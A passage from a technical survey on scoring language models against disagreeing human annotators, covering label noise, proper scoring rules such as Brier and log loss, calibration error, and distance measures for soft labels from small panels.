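The score rises with A as long as η is below (c − 1)/c, which is two thirds for a three-label task like NLI. Noise of this kind lowers the score of every model that does better than chance and narrows the gaps between models without changing their expected order.

Toner and Storkey also prove that no other kind of noise guarantees this for every possible set of models. Real panels don't quite have the required kind of noise, because they make mistakes far more often on near ties than on clear items. But keeping the best possible model, a perfect match to people, first in expectation only requires that the correct label be the most likely gold label on every item. A vote by randomly drawn people meets this weaker condition.

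Two imperfect models can still swap ranks when they are scored against small panels instead of the population majority. Suppose 50 items split 52/48 and another 50 split 90/10. Model A agrees with the population majority on 45 of the near ties and 40 of the clear items, for a score of 85. Model B agrees on 30 of the near ties and all 50 clear items, for a score of 80. Their expected scores against the majority answers of five-person panels are about 66 for Model A and 75 for Model B. But this reversal does little to support the claim about larger models, because Model A gave the unpopular answer on ten items where 90% of people agree.

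The comparisons above use expected scores, but a single test can turn out differently. If the models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% make their mistakes independently and are tested on 200 two-label items, the weaker model would score higher about 0.2% of the time when the gold labels are correct. That rises to about 15% when 32% of the gold labels are wrong at random. A small reversal on a small, contested test set may therefore be due to chance.

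### Rankings when the annotators change

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) measured how much rankings depend on who the annotators are. In their data, people judge the outputs of competing AI systems, and each system's score is its average credit. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the annotators, ranked the systems again, and recorded how much each system's rank moved.

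STABLEVAL compares majority voting with its own method of the same name. The method assumes that each output has a true quality level and estimates how often each annotator reports one level when another is correct. It then uses the labels to calculate how likely each level is. Suppose an output has a 0.6 probability of being correct, 0.3 of being partly correct and 0.1 of being wrong. If a partly correct output earns half a point, this output gets 0.75 points. A majority vote for "correct" would give it a full point.

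The last two columns show the standard deviation of a system's rank, averaged over the systems. Lower values mean a more stable ranking.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Outputs judged unanimously | Majority vote | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations with chatbots) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 |
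| MSLR (summaries of medical research) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Majority voting was less stable than STABLEVAL on MT-Bench, where people disagreed most, but the typical shift was modest, at a quarter of a rank. With all the annotators included, both methods ranked the six systems in the same order. On MSLR, which had only 39 outputs, majority voting was more stable. In simulations where 40% of the annotators were adversarial, majority voting still had a ranking accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL.

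Bonagiri and colleagues also offer a proof that a majority-vote ranking can't be perfectly stable if even one item depends on a single vote. This holds only if some systems also have nearly equal scores, since one changed label won't reorder systems that are far apart. In ConvAbuse, for example, about three annotators labeled each output and more than a fifth of the outputs had split votes, but the ranking of two systems never changed.

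These results concern the effect of which annotators happen to be chosen, and do not test whether systems closer to human opinion score lower. STABLEVAL wouldn't remove such a bias, because it assumes each output has one true level and treats a persistent minority view as an annotator's strictness, leniency or error.

### Gold labels with a consistent slant

A perfect match has lower expected accuracy than a rival only if the gold labels consistently differ from the population's view and the rival has learned the difference. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and on 100 of them the annotation guidelines require a label that most people would not choose. A perfect match gets the other 900 right and scores 90%. A rival that gets 855 of the 900 right and gives the required label on 80 of the 100 scores 93.5%, although it agrees with the population majority on at most 87.5% of all items. If the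 rival had not learned the guidelines at all, it would score only 85.5%. The rival has to give the required label on more than 45 of the 100 to overtake the perfect match.

Some items with a gold label of entailment or contradiction are later judged neutral. In the photograph version of their items, Riedler and colleagues found that a majority of the five new annotators chose neutral on 22.67% of the items originally labelled entailment and 14.67% of those originally labelled contradiction. Few items switched between entailment and contradiction. On the items that moved to neutral, a model that matched the new annotators would score lower against the original labels than one that had learned to predict those labels.

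Changing the type of annotator can have a similar effect. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of AI responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the crowd's label differed from the experts' 23.6% of the time. Some of that is chance, since the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs in the whole dataset. But three language models that judged a sample of the pairs all agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts. One of them matched the crowd's label 53.8% of the time and the experts' label 46.9% of the time, so its measured accuracy was about 7 points lower when the experts' labels were used as gold.

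The six AI systems that produced the responses ranked in the same order with both groups of annotators. Jha cautions that this is weak evidence of stability. Only one gap between neighbouring systems was large, and the closest two were 0.8 points apart, with a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs of responses at random, the two groups' rankings differed 28% of the time. Changing annotators typically moved a system's win rate by about 2 points, and Jha estimates that the same shifts would reorder at least one pair of systems in 86% of rankings of ten systems.

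The clearest evidence that models learn the quirks of a dataset's labels comes from image recognition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and had five crowd workers check each flagged item. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. A majority agreed on a specific correction for 1,428 of these. Northcutt and colleagues then ranked 34 image classifiers on the correctable images alone. NASNet-large, one of the bigger networks, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

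They suggest that larger networks learn systematic labelling errors more closely, or that researchers chose these networks' designs because they scored well on the faulty labels. However, the reversal is probably smaller than it appears, because the program used ResNet-50's predictions both to find ImageNet errors and to propose corrections. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably the closely related ResNet-18. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

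In this case the larger network gained from the faulty labels, but the claim at issue is true only if a smaller model gains from them. That could happen if the smaller model had trained on the dataset's own labels and the larger one had not. It is less likely when both are general-purpose models from the same family.

Madaan and colleagues provide a partial check, since they scored six such models on ChaosNLI against both the original gold labels and the 100-person majority labels. On the MNLI part, two pairs of models changed places:

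| Model | Original gold labels | 100-person majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% |

Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B come from the same developer, and Mixtral, the larger model, did better on the original labels, which is again the opposite of what the claim requires. The order was the same on the SNLI part and on the third part, which asks for the likelier of two explanations. Llama 3.1 70B beat the 405B version on the third part by 0.9 points on the original labels. But it also won by 1.1 points on the majority labels, so poor gold labels don't explain why the larger model scored lower.

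Faulty labels can lower a strong model's score considerably without changing its rank. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined are wrong, and that language models may perform up to 15% better once the labels are corrected. The correction may also raise a smaller model's score, so the ranking may not change.

### Hedged answers and two-label answers

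A model may also hedge on an ambiguous item by giving more than one label. On an item with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the answer "entailment or neutral" covers the views of 90% of people, but it gets no credit in an exact comparison with a single gold label. Suppose a fifth of the items in a test are contested. A model that hedges on all of them and gets every other item right scores 80%. A model that always gives one label, and gets 95% of the clear items and 70% of the contested ones right, scores 90%.

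Whether the hedge deserves credit depends on which answers each rater finds reasonable, and ordinary annotation doesn't record that. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from response sets, where a rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic. In one case, 60 think only "yes" is reasonable and 40 think only "no" is. In another, all 100 think both answers are reasonable, and 60 pick "yes" when forced to choose. Both cases produce the same forced-choice data, but everyone in the first would disagree with the answer "it could be either", while everyone in the second would agree. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't in general be recovered from forced choices, even when raters make no mistakes, unless the options include one for each combination of answers, such as "maybe"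 for "both yes and no".

The researchers illustrate the consequences with five language models that judged online comments for toxicity. Raters had to choose a single answer, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then checked how often each model made the same decision as people about which comments to suppress. If raters would never have accepted "toxic" as well, the model that agreed most with the majority labels also matched people's decisions most often. If they would have accepted it 30% of the time, the model that agreed most with the majority labels was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matched people's decisions 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Whether majority labels identify the best model therefore depends on the assumed rate, which nobody measured for these comments.

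Hedging can affect a model's score only if the answer format allows it. It can lower the score when the model writes its answer in its own words, or when a test lets the model select several labels but gives credit for only one. Hedging didn't cause Llama's errors on MNLI, because the model's answer was always one of the three labels.

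## Proper scoring rules and the label they are applied to

Top-choice accuracy depends only on a model's most probable label, so scoring all of the model's probabilities can provide more information. Meteorologists developed ways to do this decades ago, because a forecast of a 30% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on a single day. Their methods also work for human labels, but the result depends on which label the probabilities are scored against.

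### Scoring probabilities

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. For each forecast, take the probability given to each category and subtract what happened, which is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. Then square the differences and add them up. The Brier score is the average of these sums. It is 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right, and 2 for one who is always certain and wrong. (A common version for yes-or-no events is half as large.)

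In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by giving rain a 30% chance every time, which scores 0.42. A 20% chance every time scores 0.44. Ruling out rain every time scores 0.60, although that forecast is right on 7 of the 10 occasions.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. A scoring rule is proper if forecasting the outcomes' true probabilities scores at least as well on average as any other forecast. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average.

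The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a model gives label j the probability q_j, and the label turns out to be k, its losses are

Brier loss = (1 − q_k)² + the sum of q_j² over the other labels

Log loss = −ln q_k.

Lower is better for both. The proof for the Brier loss takes a few lines. Multiplying out the first square gives

Brier loss = 1 − 2q_k + Σ q_j²,

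where the sum now runs over all the labels. If label k occurs with probability p_k, the average loss is

1 − 2 Σ p_j q_j + Σ q_j².

Adding and subtracting Σ p_j² turns this into

expected Brier loss = (1 − Σ p_j²) + Σ (q_j − p_j)².

The model's probabilities appear only in the last term, which is the squared distance between the model's distribution and the true one. This term is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

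If the labels come from randomly chosen people, p is the human label distribution, and the first term is the probability that two people chosen at random would disagree about the item. No model can reduce this term. It is 0 when everyone agrees on the item, 0.43 for the Cuba item (a 69 to 31 split) and 0.60 for "Sorry but that's how it is" (a 48 to 40 to 12 split).

The expected log loss splits in the same way. Its irreducible part is the entropy of the human distribution, −Σ p_j ln p_j, which is another measure of how divided people are. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_j ln(p_j/q_j), which is zero only when q matches p exactly.

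When two models are scored on the same items, the irreducible part of the loss is the same for both, so their expected losses differ only because of how far each model's predictions are from the distribution of people's answers. When they are scored on different items, the irreducible part can differ too. A model that matched people exactly would have an expected Brier loss of 0.43 on a test of items like the Cuba one, and a much cruder model could have a lower loss on a test where everyone agrees. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of cases. They also point out that the common remedy of rescaling each score against that of a simple reference forecast generally makes a proper score improper.

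### Accuracy and the probability of the gold label

Top-choice accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If the label comes from a randomly chosen person, a model that exactly matches the distribution of human labels has the highest possible expected accuracy, but so does every other model with the same top label. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that with two labels, the score depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half, so a model that reports 0.51 gets the same score as one that reports 0.99.

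Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, the average probability that a model gives to the gold label, is improper despite its intuitive appeal. The score uses more of the model's prediction than the top choice. But when the label comes from a random person, the score's expected value equals expected sampled accuracy, so a model can raise it by overstating how much people agree.

The linear score and the log loss both depend only on q_k, the probability the model gave to the label that occurred, but taking the logarithm changes which forecast is best. As a model becomes more certain of the majority label, its linear score on the minority's labels falls only to zero, while its log loss on them grows without limit.

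### The same rule with a different label

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the probabilities of the process that produced the labels. If each label comes from a person drawn at random from a population, the best forecast is that population's label distribution. If the test stores the majority label instead, the label is always the same, and the best forecast is complete certainty in it. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that adjusting a model's confidence to fit voted labels therefore targets the wrong distribution whenever people disagree.

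When people split 60 to 40 on an item, a model that reports 0.60 and 0.40 matches them exactly but scores worse against the majority label than a model that reports 0.95 and 0.05. The matching model has a Brier loss of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and the confident model has a loss of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The order reverses when the models are scored against a random annotator's label. The disagreement between annotators then gives both models an irreducible expected loss of 0.48. This is the matching model's whole loss, while the confident model loses a further 2 × 0.35² = 0.245, for a total of 0.725.

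The table below adds the other scores for the same two models.

| Score | Label used | Matching model (0.60, 0.40) | Confident model (0.95, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice accuracy (higher is better) | Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Random annotator | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the label (higher is better) | Majority | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| | Random annotator | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Brier loss (lower is better) | Majority | 0.32 | 0.005 |
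| | Random annotator | 0.48 | 0.725 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | Majority | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| | Random annotator | 0.67 | 1.23 |

The matching model scores better than the other model only when a strictly proper rule is applied to a random annotator's label. The two models tie on accuracy against the majority label, but the matching model scores much worse on Brier loss against the same label, even though both models give the same answer. Replacing accuracy with a proper score while keeping the old gold labels would therefore penalize a good model of human disagreement more than before.

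A small panel's majority label falls between a random annotator's label and the population majority. On a 60/40 item, the best forecast for the more popular label is its chance of winning the vote, which is 0.68 with a panel of five and 0.85 with a panel of 25. The matching model has a lower expected Brier loss than the confident model with panels of up to 13, but a higher one from 15 upwards (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). A larger panel therefore gives a more reliable majority label but a worse target for a model of how people divide.

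A test needs only one label per item to favour the right model on average, as long as the label comes from a randomly chosen member of the population. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for tasks where the aim is to agree with individual people. In these tasks, the score against one random rater is an unbiased estimate of how well a classifier agrees with people in the population, so it ranks classifiers correctly in expectation. The score against a panel's majority vote can be biased and can reverse the ranking. For example, if 60% of people would call every item positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" agrees with 60% of people, but its score against the majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

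When several raters have labelled an item, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each of them separately and averaging the scores. With the Brier or log loss, this ranks models in the same order as their distance from the soft label, because the two differ only by an amount that is the same for every model. (Soft labels from small panels are themselves noisy.)

Their argument also applies to plain accuracy. In the earlier example of 50 near ties and 50 clear items, Model A scored 85 and Model B scored 80 against the population majority. Scored against one random person per item, Model B gets about 70 and Model A about 63, because Model A's extra correct answers on near ties match only slightly more people than the opposite answers would.

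Resnick and colleagues don't recommend this for every task. If a tumour is either present or absent, and missing it does the same harm however obvious it was, they would score the classifier against the biopsy. They prove that where no such check exists, no fixed panel size reliably gives the same score as the truth.

A proper scoring rule gives the model that matches the human split the best score on average, but a worse model can still score better on a particular test. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of 100 items, and each item is scored against one random label. A model that reports 0.95 would almost never get a lower Brier loss than the matching model, which reports 0.60. A model that reports 0.70, which is much closer to the human split, would do so about 13% of the time.

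The label also has to be a random draw. The first label of each MNLI pair doesn't qualify, because the person who wrote the statement supplied it.

### Calibration when people disagree

The choice of label also affects calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, it is correct on 80% of the items where it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups items by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size.

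Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that when accuracy means agreement with the majority, a classifier that matches human disagreement exactly can get a poor expected calibration error (ECE). They imagined a classifier whose probabilities are the exact shares of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators who chose each label. Its top choice is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence on the SNLI part is only about 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that they trained on SNLI, has a much better ECE of 0.14 even though its probabilities are far from the human shares. To get a perfect ECE, the imagined classifier would have to abandon those shares and give its top choice 100% on every item.

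Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with people item by item:

- The entropy error is the entropy of the model's distribution minus that of the human one. It shows whether the model is about as undecided as people are, but a model that reports 40/60 where people split 60/40 has no error at all.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as people do. It is stricter than accuracy but doesn't depend on the size of the probabilities.
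- The distribution error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. A model that reports 95/5 on a 60/40 item has an error of 0.35.

They tested these measures on RoBERTa before and after temperature scaling, a standard correction that applies one temperature, here 2, to all of a model's outputs. The entropy row gives the average absolute error.

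| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after scaling | Exact match to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Entropy error (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Distribution error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling almost solved the problem as measured by ECE, but it improved the distribution error much less. It reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of items on which RoBERTa matched people almost perfectly. To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the share of votes for each label as a classifier's output. These small human samples had far lower errors than RoBERTa, with or without scaling. The comparison favors the samples slightly, because their 20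 votes are among the 100 they are scored against, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Baan and colleagues describe their distribution error, the total variation distance, as a proper scoring rule. When the full human distribution is available, the error is smallest when the model matches it exactly. But with only one annotator's label k, the error is 1 − q_k, where q_k is the probability the model gives that label. This is one minus the linear score, so it is improper. The measure suits datasets like ChaosNLI, which have many votes per item, but researchers can't estimate it by averaging over single labels as they can with the Brier and log losses.

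Tao and colleagues still use expected calibration error (ECE), but they draw each item's label at random from its annotators' votes. A model whose probabilities match the vote shares then has no calibration error beyond sampling noise. In an artificial example with three groups of points, one of which had labels split 70/30, they fitted temperature scaling to the majority labels. ECE against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against random annotators' labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature of 0.62 made the model more confident when it should have become less confident.

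On real data, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels usually adjusted confidence in the right direction, but not far enough. For a version of RoBERTa tested on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, it reduced ECE against random annotators' labels from 27.79% to 10.55%. Fitting the temperature to the full vote shares instead reduced ECE to 3.22%. Fitting it to one random annotation per item worked just as well (2.82%), as the theory predicts.

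They had an easy task, however, since about 1,550 items were available to estimate a single number. Tao and colleagues also tried a method that uses only the majority labels, not the individual annotations. On every item, it moves the same small amount of probability from the majority label to the other labels. This brought the error down to 4.16%. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the model's confidence in general, which doesn't require knowing which items divide people.

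A model can have a perfect ECE against random annotators and still be wrong about how people split on each item. Suppose half of the items split 90/10 and half split 60/40, and a model reports 0.75 for the more popular label on all of them. People choose that label 75% of the time on average, so the model's ECE is zero, although its estimate is off by 15 points on every item. The Brier loss penalizes this error, which may be why *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports a Brier score against the human distribution alongside a version of ECE.

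### When proper scores disagree

Even with the right label, a strictly proper rule doesn't settle which of two imperfect models is better. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that strict propriety identifies the best forecast but in general guarantees nothing about forecasts close to it. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that two strictly proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently.

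Two proper scoring rules can rank the same models differently, even on a single two-label item. Suppose people split 90 to 10, and one model reports 0.99 for the popular label while another reports 0.75. The first model's squared distance from people is 0.016 and the second's is 0.045, so the first scores better on Brier loss. But the first model's Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.144 and the second's is 0.072, so the second scores better on log loss. Both rankings are valid, so which model is closer to people depends on the measure.

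The two rules disagree because they weight decisions differently. Suppose a moderator hides any comment that more than a certain share of people would find offensive, and 10% of people would object to a particular comment. A model that reports 1% leads to the wrong decision if the threshold is between 1% and 10%, and a model that reports 25% does so if the threshold is between 10% and 25%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that, under mild conditions, expresses any proper score for a two-way outcome as a weighted total of the losses at all such thresholds. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally, while top-choice accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of one half. The log loss gives a threshold c a weight proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 2% counts about eight times as much as one of 20%.

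The log loss therefore depends heavily on the probability a model gives to rare labels. On the Liddy item, 2 of 100 people chose contradiction, possibly through carelessness. A model that gives contradiction zero probability but otherwise matches people closely has an almost perfect Brier loss and an infinite expected log loss. Where a few labels are likely to be mistakes, the Brier loss is probably the safer choice.

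The choice between proper scores can even reverse the apparent effect of a model's general ability. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models written reports on games in progress of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, and had them forecast how the games would develop. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. For matching questions, the models forecast the amount itself by giving five values that the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

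Merrill and colleagues compared the forecasts with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard benchmarks. On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of +0.45 across 27 models. On the questions about amounts, more capable models had better scores at the shortest horizon, with a correlation of +0.67, but worse scores at the longest, with a correlation of −0.42 across 28 models. The 95% interval for the longest-horizon correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the evidence from the games alone is not strong.

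The score for amounts was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies the Brier score to the question "will the outcome be at most this much?" for every possible amount and adds up the results. The Brier score at a single threshold is strictly proper for the probability of exceeding that threshold. It is proper but not strictly proper for the whole forecast, because any forecast with the right probability at the threshold gets the best possible score, whatever probabilities it gives for other amounts.

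Suppose a treasury has an even chance of ending at 100 or at 300. One forecast gives 100 a probability of 0.7 and 300 a probability of 0.3. Another gives 100 and 1,000 a probability of 0.5 each. On whether the treasury will exceed 200, the second forecast is exactly right and the first is 20 percentage points too low. Under CRPS, the first forecast's expected loss is 0.2² × 200 = 8 above the minimum, and the second's is 0.5² × 700 = 175 above it. The true distribution, which neither forecaster reported, would get the best expected score under both CRPS and a proper rule applied to the yes-or-no question.

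Something similar happened in the games. More capable models raised their 90th-percentile forecasts, apparently because they predicted that growth would continue, while their lowest forecasts hardly moved relative to the outcomes. When growth broke down, the high forecasts were far from the result, which worsened the CRPS. To rule out differences between the two kinds of question, Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the forecasts of amounts, using the four question types where declines were common. On these identical outputs, capability correlated at +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with CRPS.

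Despite the reversal, the more capable models did better in one respect. Outcomes should fall below a model's 90% value 90% of the time. Across all the models, they did so only 61% of the time, but the more capable models came closer to 90%. Their high values were more often high enough, though the scoring rule penalized them heavily when they were too high.

The effect also seems to require growth that speeds up and then collapses. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, which grew exponentially before an intervention, and +0.61 in series that grew steadily before a similar collapse.

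These forecasts show that more capable models can do better on one proper score and worse on another. They are not evidence about human disagreement, because each forecast concerns an uncertain event with a single outcome. The same choice of score can arise with human ratings on a scale, such as the sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6 in LeWiDi-2025. A test could score only the probability that a rating is 4 or more, or the whole spread of ratings, and a model that does well on the first may do badly on the second.

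## Measuring the match when only a few people labelled each item

Scoring a model against randomly chosen annotators one at a time ranks models correctly on average if the scoring rule is strictly proper. Many researchers instead turn each item's labels into a soft label and measure how far the model's probabilities are from it. With 100 annotators, the soft label is close to the human label distribution, but most datasets have only a handful of annotators per item. If 20% of a population would choose neutral and three people label the item, the observed share for neutral can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. With so few labels, only some distance measures still favour the right model on average.

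### What each measure compares

In the table, p_j is the share of people who choose label j, q_j is the model's probability for that label, and Σ is a sum over labels.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs(p_j − q_j) | How much probability has to move for the two distributions to match? |
| Manhattan distance | Σ abs(p_j − q_j) | The same, doubled |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ p_j ln(p_j/q_j) | How much log loss does the model add when it predicts a random person's label? |
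| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average KL divergence of p and of q from their midpoint, (p + q)/2 | How much does a label reveal about whether it came from people or the model? |
| Wasserstein distance | Σ abs(P_j − Q_j), where P_j and Q_j are the totals up to and including label j | How far along an ordered scale does probability have to move? |
| Entropy correlation | Correlation across items between −Σ p_j ln p_j and −Σ q_j ln q_j | Are the items that divide people the ones on which the model is undecided? |
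| Soft micro F1 | 2 Σ min(p_j, q_j) / Σ (p_j + q_j), with both sums over all items | How much do the two sets of labels overlap? |

KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that someone chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69) and doesn't change if p and q swap places. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the labels. In one item from LeWiDi-2025, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one model gives all its probability to a rating of 1, and another gives half to 1 and half to 6. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the four ratings. The Wasserstein distance is 0.75 for the first model and 1.75 for the second, because 6 is further than 1 from the ratings of 2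 and 3.

Entropy correlation does not measure which labels the model favours or how confident it is overall. A model could get a perfect score while choosing the wrong majority label every time, so the measure is useful only alongside another one.

In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2026), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues derived new measures from fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong to a category to some degree. They compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using six measures. Training on individual annotations or on soft labels worked best across the measures. The researchers rate soft micro F1 among the best measures for this kind of data.

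When each annotator chooses exactly one label, soft micro F1 in the form above equals 1 minus the average total variation distance. This is because each item's overlap, Σ min(p_j, q_j), equals 1 minus its total variation distance, and every item adds 2 to the denominator. The two measures are then equivalent, so they share the same faults. They can differ when annotators may select several labels.

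### The error a small panel adds

Suppose n people, drawn at random from the population, label an item, and s_j is the share of them who choose label j. On average s_j equals p_j, and its variance is p_j(1 − p_j)/n. The expected squared distance between the model and the soft label is therefore

E[Σ (q_j − s_j)²] = Σ (q_j − p_j)² + (1 − Σ p_j²)/n.

The first term is the true squared distance, and the second is the noise from the small panel. With n = 1, the formula gives the expected Brier loss against a single random annotator. The noise term doesn't contain q, so it is the same for every model, and expected scores rank the models in the same order as the true distances.

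Scores are not comparable between datasets with different panel sizes. On an item that splits 60/40, a model that matches people exactly has an expected squared distance of 0.16 from a panel of three and 0.0048 from a panel of 100. Researchers can correct for this if each item has at least two labels. The expected value of (1 − Σ s_j²)/(n − 1) equals the noise term, so subtracting this quantity from each item's squared distance gives an unbiased estimate of the true distance. The estimate can be negative for a single item, but the average over many items is still sound.

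KL divergence from the soft label behaves in much the same way. A small panel adds roughly (c − 1)/(2n) to it, where c is the number of labels and n the number of annotators per item, and the addition is again the same for every model. An experiment by Guneet Kohli in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* can be used to check this. Kohli trained one model on ChaosNLI soft labels and others on majority labels softened by the same amount on every item. Scored against all 100 annotators, the soft-label model had a divergence of 0.136 and the best of the others 0.175. When Kohli used 80 annotators for training and the other 20 for scoring, the figures rose to 0.171 and 0.212. For three labels, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.04 when the scoring panel shrinks from 100 to 20. Both figures rose by close to that amount, and the gap between them hardly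 changed.

### How Manhattan distance can favour an overconfident model

The fixed guess that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of the quantity being estimated, while the one that minimizes expected absolute error is the median. For a soft label, which is the share of a panel that chose a given label, the mean is the true share, but the median can be some way from it when the panel is small.

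Take a two-label item on which 20% of people would choose neutral, labelled by three people. The chance that none of them chooses neutral is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the median observed share is 0. A model that reports 0 has an expected absolute error of 0.200 on neutral, while one that reports the true 0.2 has an expected error of

0.512 × 0.200 + 0.384 × 0.133 + 0.096 × 0.467 + 0.008 × 0.800 = 0.205.

With two labels, these figures are also the total variation distances, and the Manhattan distances are twice as large. Under either measure, the model that predicts the true share gets the worse score. The difference is small here, but it grows when the minority is smaller. If 10% would choose neutral, the error is 0.100 for the model that predicts 0 and 0.146 for the one that predicts 0.1. The expected squared distance ranks these two models correctly, at 0.080 and 0.060.

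The next table gives the report that minimises expected Manhattan distance on a two-label item.

| True minority share | 3 annotators | 4 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The distortion sometimes favours overstating disagreement. With four annotators and a true minority share of 0.4, for example, the best report is an even split. But with n annotators, the best report is zero whenever the true share is below 1 − 0.5^(1/n). That limit is about 21% with three annotators, 13% with five and 7% with ten. With ChaosNLI's 100 annotators per item, it is 0.7%, so the problem practically disappears.

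Jensen–Shannon divergence has a milder form of the same fault. With three annotators and a true share of 0.2, a model gets the lowest expected divergence by predicting about 0.14 rather than 0.2.

A test built to reward matching people could also score a larger model below an overconfident smaller one that matches people less well, if the test uses Manhattan distance and small panels.

### Why LeWiDi changed its measure

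The organisers of the LeWiDi competitions have used both kinds of measure. In 2023 they ranked teams by cross-entropy, −Σ s_j ln q_j, which is the average log loss over an item's annotators. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) prioritised it over a conventional score against the majority label because the tasks were subjective and they could not assume that a true answer existed. Between two and eight people labelled each item.

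For the 2025 competition, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance on the irony and NLI datasets and with Wasserstein distance on the two rating-scale datasets. They cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who showed that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit two-label tasks better. Rizzi and colleagues also found that the measures they examined had limitations for fair comparison on tasks with more than two labels.

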